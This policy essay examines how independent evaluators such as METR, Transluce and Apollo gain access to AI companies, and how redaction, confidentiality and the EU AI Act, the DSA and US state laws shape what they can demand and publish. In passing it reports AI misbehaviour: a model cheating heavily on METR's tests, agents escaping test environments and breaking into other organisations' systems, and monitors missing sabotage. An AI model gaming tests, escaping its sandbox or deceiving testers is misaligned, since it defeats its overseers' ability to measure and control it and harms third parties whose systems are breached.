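Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic considers information about computing power and training, for example, to be commercially sensitive, and a rival who learned its methods could save months of work. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, because if AI is already advancing dangerously fast, helping every other developer catch up makes matters worse. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's study of the company's research speed, saying the confidential details could speed up its competitors.

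But what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, a person familiar with past reviews told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The reviewer should therefore see the secret and publish a ratio, a range or a summary. METR could report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without revealing how much computing power Anthropic had used. A useful test is whether a passage would teach a competitor how to do something. A statement that a monitor missed 12% of sabotage attempts would not, but the monitor's full instructions might.

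Companies also worry that reviewers will leak what they learn. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes an evaluator's six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A company should ask for precautions like these before it refuses to show a document.

Companies may claim that legal exposure justifies withholding more than it does. Lawyers have to be able to give blunt advice, and engineers might stop asking for it if they expected an opponent in court to read the answer. In the United States, showing legal advice to an outsider can also end its legal protection, and the company may later have to hand it over in a lawsuit. The company can reasonably withhold the advice from the reviewer, but not the facts the advice was about. If a lawyer wrote a memo about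 a filter that was off for a year, the reviewer can do without the memo but needs the history of the filter's settings. The company should also list every document it withholds, with the date, author and general subject, so the reviewer can see how much is missing.

A general fear of being sued does not justify withholding information. Every serious error creates that risk, so a company could cite it to withhold the very evidence the reviewer needs. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but it does not list legal exposure as a reason.

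The letter also leaves out a real risk, that staff will stop writing candidly. If employees expect outsiders to read their messages, they may discuss awkward subjects by phone. Nobody would then write that a practice was "not publicly defensible", and both the company and the reviewer would lose a useful warning.

Air accident investigators have a good way of using confidential records without publishing them in full. US law prevents the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but its investigators listen to them and can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. A reviewer of an AI company could similarly read staff messages about the system under review, but describe people only by their roles and quote a message only when the exact words matter. Colleagues might still guess who "an engineer on the filter team" was, so some staff would put less in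 writing. The reviewer could partly make up for this by interviewing whoever approved the decision.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to control

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices could take them to rivals.

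One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. This might stop some leaks, but staff could hardly speak in confidence to an evaluator with a colleague watching. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which seems reasonable for individuals. But if the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not have teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could replace it.

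Stan (2026) recounts in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic replied that strict control did not describe all of its work with evaluators, because its established partners decide for themselves how to work, what to conclude and what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they get to know its models. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

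Anthropic is right that new firms are more likely to misunderstand what they see, but it could correct their mistakes just as well with a right to comment on a draft. A new evaluator that hopes for a second contract is also the least likely to resist when Anthropic asks for a change.

OpenAI had set out its own position on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to Constantin, it contains seven principles for outside assessments. Companies would get time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, and could request redactions. Ahmad also wrote that assessors should have enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

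Giving a company time to fix a problem before publication makes sense for a security flaw, but less for a finding that staff skipped a required test, since publishing that finding would not help an attacker. The report should also describe what the assessor originally found. If a monitor missed 30% of attacks in June and 5% after a repair in September, readers need both figures, or they will think the monitor was good all along.

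### The terms evaluators have accepted

The agreements evaluators have signed differ a great deal, even for the same evaluator. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published in June 2026 about the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. But a month earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Review | The company's power over the report | What the reviewer could tell readers |
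|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Each could redact its own non-public information, or leave without anyone announcing it | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report | That OpenAI had this power |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
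| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it did, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Any attestation that OpenAI declined to give, and the effect on its conclusions |

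Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR is better than the one Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions.

A company that can block a report may still let it be published. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI let METR publish all this. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI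 would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning was justified, because an informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding is damaging.

An evaluator can also withhold information without the company asking. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, including which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether METR held favorable claims to the same standard.

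The right to leave silently may have been a bigger concession. Suppose ten companies join a review, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave before the end. Readers will see problems at one company in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. METR may have needed to offer this right to get four competitors to take part in a first trial. In later rounds, the reviewer could publish the list of participants at the start, so that readers would notice if a company left.

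METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* explains that comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better but also give them more reason to withhold information. A reviewer with no power to demand evidence may reasonably give up comparisons to get it, though a regulator has less need to.

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and these could include its most important finding. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its testers much more often than the public ones, the public report could not mention this. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers and might act on them. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions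 to this committee if OpenAI's staff and executives do not settle them, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation makes the final decision. A better agreement would let Transluce publish results about an internal model when OpenAI releases it, or after a fixed period if it is still unreleased.

Apollo's rule that OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely for being unfavourable is good but hard to enforce, since OpenAI could call almost any awkward figure confidential. Apollo and OpenAI could prevent many arguments by agreeing which measurements Apollo will publish before anyone knows the results. If OpenAI would have been happy for Apollo to publish that the monitor caught 95 of 100 attacks, it cannot easily claim that a result of 60 is a trade secret.

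### Telling readers what is missing

Whatever terms are agreed, the reviewer should publish what it asked for, what the company refused or removed, and how this affects each conclusion. Evaluators already do parts of this. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, of METR, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected the conclusions. For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

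SecureBio shares its reports with developers in advance so they can point out confidential business information, but keeps control of the analysis and the text. It discloses the model's settings, which tests it ran and how long it had access. If it had too little access, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk.

A reviewer that mentions only redactions can still give a false impression, because a company can also withhold information by leaving it out of the document in the first place. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, and METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

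The Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and its openness with readers. The Forum's letter offers it as an example of how to standardise such conditions, which include:

- the evaluator keeps editorial control;
- its payment does not depend on what it finds;
- it discloses conflicts of interest;
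- it publishes its methods, the access it had and the terms it accepted.

METR and SecureBio adopted AEF-1 early, and Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. A shared standard makes it easier to notice when one evaluator had much worse terms than another, but it does not force a company to offer better ones.

A statement of limits can be short. Here is one for an imaginary company, Fernhill AI, which claims that an employee reads every case before it closes a business account:

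> We tested Fernhill's claim on a random sample of 300 of the 41,000 business accounts it closed between January and June. In 12 cases (4%), the logs show that no employee opened the file before the closure. Fernhill gave us all the decision records and activity logs we requested. It let us read the conversations that led to each closure on its premises, but only for the 190 customers who agreed, so we draw no conclusion about whether the other 110 closures were justified. Citing legal advice, it refused to show us the messages we requested about staffing targets, so we cannot say whether managers knew that staff were skipping cases. Fernhill could request redactions but could not stop publication. It removed the score at which its software flags an account, which does not affect our findings. Its board has the full report.

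The statement connects each refusal to a specific question the reviewers could not answer. If they had written only that "some information was unavailable", readers might have assumed that the missing information was trivial, or that the whole review was worthless. The statement also puts pressure on Fernhill, because readers will want to know what was in the messages.

### Whether readers can trust a redacted report

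Anthropic justifies redaction by arguing that a well-informed evaluator can stand in for the public. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious users or competitors. So it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them publish what they can, along with "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

This worked fairly well for one claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR, which had the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly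 two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which could also mean 1.2. Readers with only the public version could not have worked out that the estimate was close to two.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's redacted study of research speed led many readers to expect faster AI progress. These readers clearly trust METR, but they may not have had good enough reason to change their forecasts. Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence".

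In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot criticise an evaluator's reasoning or use it to develop better standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

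Cotra's argument is a serious problem for the comparison with financial auditing. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because they know roughly what the auditor checked, and another competent auditor would have checked much the same things. There is no agreed way to measure AI's effect on the speed of research. METR's estimate was a doubling, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Another evaluator could have read the same evidence and reached a noticeably different conclusion.

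Readers can still trust findings in a redacted report if those findings need little interpretation. They can believe that nobody opened 12 of Fernhill's 300 files as long as they trust the reviewers to be honest and competent. A conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe is low also requires them to trust a long series of judgements they cannot see. For conclusions like this, the company should let a second evaluator read the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. Two evaluators who agreed might still share the same mistaken assumptions, but if they disagreed widely, readers would have reason not to rely too much on either.

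Redactions should also have an expiry date. If Anthropic released the evidence behind METR's estimate in late 2027, most of it would probably be too old to help a competitor much, and other researchers could then check how well METR had interpreted it.

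## What the law lets a reviewer demand when a company refuses

METR sees Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it. Meta's Oversight Board and the assessors at OpenAI also depend on the company's consent. A company can later reduce this access by letting the agreement lapse or by moving its most important work to a system the agreement does not cover.

Companies have dropped bigger promises than these. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safety measures. According to Just Security, little of that commitment was left after Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company could make the same argument against outside evaluators, who take up staff time and may delay a launch while a competitor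 without evaluators goes ahead.

A written contract helps a little, because the reviewer can sue if the company breaks it. But the case might take years, and the reviewer would struggle to show what it had lost because of the refusal. Most powers to force a company to answer belong to public authorities, so a private reviewer needs to know which authority could ask the question instead.

### What the European Commission can demand about models

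The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That documentation includes the main design choices in training and the reasons for them. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the information it receives is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

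The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. An organisation like METR could therefore test a model with legal authority, although it would be answering the Commission's questions rather than its own.

A developer that refuses to provide information, denies access to the model or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty for incomplete answers matters most. Facebook's statement that cross-check handled a "small number of decisions" caused it some embarrassment with the Oversight Board, but the Commission could fine an AI company hundreds of millions of euros for a similar answer.

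These powers are well suited to investigating why a model went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute could not explain Mythos 5's attack on a developer because it lacked details of the training. The Commission could demand those details if they were relevant to Anthropic's compliance. It could also ask who approved a release and on what evidence. But neither article mentions interviewing staff. The rules for models also do not cover account closures, so the Commission could not use them to find out whether a person had reviewed Belo's case.

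### The first test of these powers

In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, based on Euronews coverage, that the office sent the requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

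Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A voluntary reviewer could have asked the same questions, but could not have fined either company for leaving something out.

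The companies may be able to argue that the act does not apply, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing, and lawyers disagree.

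People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the act gives this view some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would seem to add nothing.

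The outcome may depend on whether each model was already on sale. The exemption no longer applies to released models, so the Commission has the better argument there. For unreleased models, the wording seems to favour the companies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines this as testing that a company runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent that escapes a simulation by accident does not fit that definition well.

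The exemption is probably a weak reason for refusing to answer the first questions, because the Commission can't decide whether it applies without knowing which models were involved and when the company released them. But if the companies win the wider argument, the Commission could lose much of its power over unreleased models. Outside reviewers would again need companies' consent to examine those models, at the stage when companies make many of their most important safety decisions.

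On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the cases would be the first under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### Audits and data under the Digital Services Act

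The Digital Services Act covers account closures, but its strongest powers apply only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Facebook and Instagram have both been designated.

Under Article 37, a designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditors "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer their spoken or written questions. The auditors cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and their fee cannot depend on the result.

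In these audits, the auditor has to check whether people take part in appeals, because Article 20 forbids platforms to decide users' complaints solely by automated means. Log data and staffing figures would be relevant evidence, since they can show when staff approve decisions without really reviewing them. Article 17 already requires companies to tell users about any automation used in the original decision.

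Article 40 lets the Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company is based, demand data to check compliance. They can also require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. For example, knowing what the company had tested a moderation classifier on would help them find the cause of an error in it.

Since October 2025, outside researchers have been able to request internal data under the same article. A national regulator first vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and affiliated with a research organisation. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request on security or trade-secret grounds. This is the only power in these laws that some private reviewers could use on their own initiative. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health,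 so researchers can't use this power to investigate one person's ban.

Companies can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties and up to 1% for giving the Commission misleading information. The main difficulty is that the duties may not apply to AI companies. The act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but an audit of its search function might not cover account bans.

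### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the developers of the largest models. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models. All three laws deal with catastrophic risks, which California defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

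California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model before releasing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

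An incident report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could fill this in correctly without revealing who made a decision or why it went wrong. The law gives officials no special power to ask for more, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation. Companies may never report some incidents to the state, because a loss of control qualifies only if somebody was killed or injured. A company could therefore argue that an attack on another firm's servers does not count.

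New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the California law closely. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With the short deadline, the state will hear of incidents sooner, but companies rarely know the cause of an error within three days. The office will learn the cause only if it receives a fuller account later.

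Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of published documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026). The attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the act does not let private parties sue.

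The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. This would reveal the cause of an error only if it was a broken rule or a faulty control. The framework has to address risks from internal use of models. If Anthropic had promised in its framework, for example, to run its biological-weapons filters on all internal traffic, an auditor could have asked for the filters' settings and found that the filters were off for contractors. Without such a promise, the auditor might have had no reason to look.

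The developer and the auditor may disagree about what is "reasonably necessary". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to accept the developer's view. The rules on conflicts of interest may weaken that incentive but cannot remove it.

| Law | Who gets information | Would it reveal whether a person or an automated system decided? | Would it reveal why an error occurred? |
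|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | For safety decisions about models, if the Commission asks | Probably, for errors in models |
| Digital Services Act | Auditors, regulators and vetted researchers | Yes, for moderation on very large platforms | Often, for errors in moderation software |
| California SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, through fixed reports | No | Rarely |
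| New York RAISE Act | The state, through fixed reports | No | Rarely |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | For safety decisions covered by the framework | Only if a broken rule or faulty control caused it |

None of these laws would have helped Belo find out why it lost its accounts. The three state laws concern catastrophes, the AI Act's rules for models do not cover account bans, and the Digital Services Act protects users in the EU, while Belo is in Argentina. Belo could have sued Anthropic, and a court might have ordered the company to hand over its records, but few companies would sue over losing access to a chatbot for 15 hours. For most customers outside Europe, a voluntary board may be the only realistic way to get such a decision reviewed.

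For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. A company that wanted to hide something serious could easily decide to pay California's fine, though it would also have to consider the bad publicity.

### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

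*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of its board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

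The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor could even review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. She is still right about the gap, and lawmakers can fill it. The Digital Services Act, for example, has rules on auditors' other work for the company, their fees and their expertise.

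The four layers also do not specify what the auditor may see, how often assessments must happen, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. Almost any outside assessment would satisfy them, so OpenAI's claim that its narrow pilots fulfil the accord is hard to dispute but means little. An auditor could also confirm that a company's monitoring works without learning who made any particular decision.

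The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have been circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act since 2026. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. That would settle who qualifies as an auditor and could make auditors less dependent on the companies that hire them.

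### Voluntary or compulsory access

Reviewers have gained access faster through voluntary agreements than through the law. One METR employee found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, five months before the Commission could enforce its rules for models. Amodei promised employee-like access in September, and METR's team began work in October. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026 but will not require audits until 2028. The Commission took about three months to send its questions after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it had still not opened a formal case in early December.

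Voluntary access can also reveal more than a legal demand. An embedded evaluator can explore a company's internal systems, whereas a regulator has to explain why it needs information. Staff may speak more freely to an evaluator who cannot fine their employer, although the dismissals at OpenAI have probably made some of them more cautious.

Compulsory access also covers companies that would never volunteer. A voluntary system may examine the most cooperative companies thoroughly and miss the most dangerous one. A law also weakens the argument Anthropic used when it changed its safety policy, because competitors have to accept the same scrutiny and delays.

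Laws are more permanent than promises, but they can change too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies can also treat a legal minimum as all they have to provide, so replacing voluntary access with a weak law could leave reviewers worse off.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If a company promises reviewers access in that framework, refusing them could violate state law, and the Illinois auditor may check whether the company kept the promise. The company can still change its framework, but California requires it to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, so the reviewer would at least have a public explanation to challenge.

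A reviewer should also be free to report a refusal to an authority that can compel an answer. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but outside evaluators are not employees and may have signed strict confidentiality agreements. The access agreement should therefore state that nothing in it prevents the reviewer from reporting a suspected violation to the Commission or a state attorney general, or from giving them evidence the company considers confidential.
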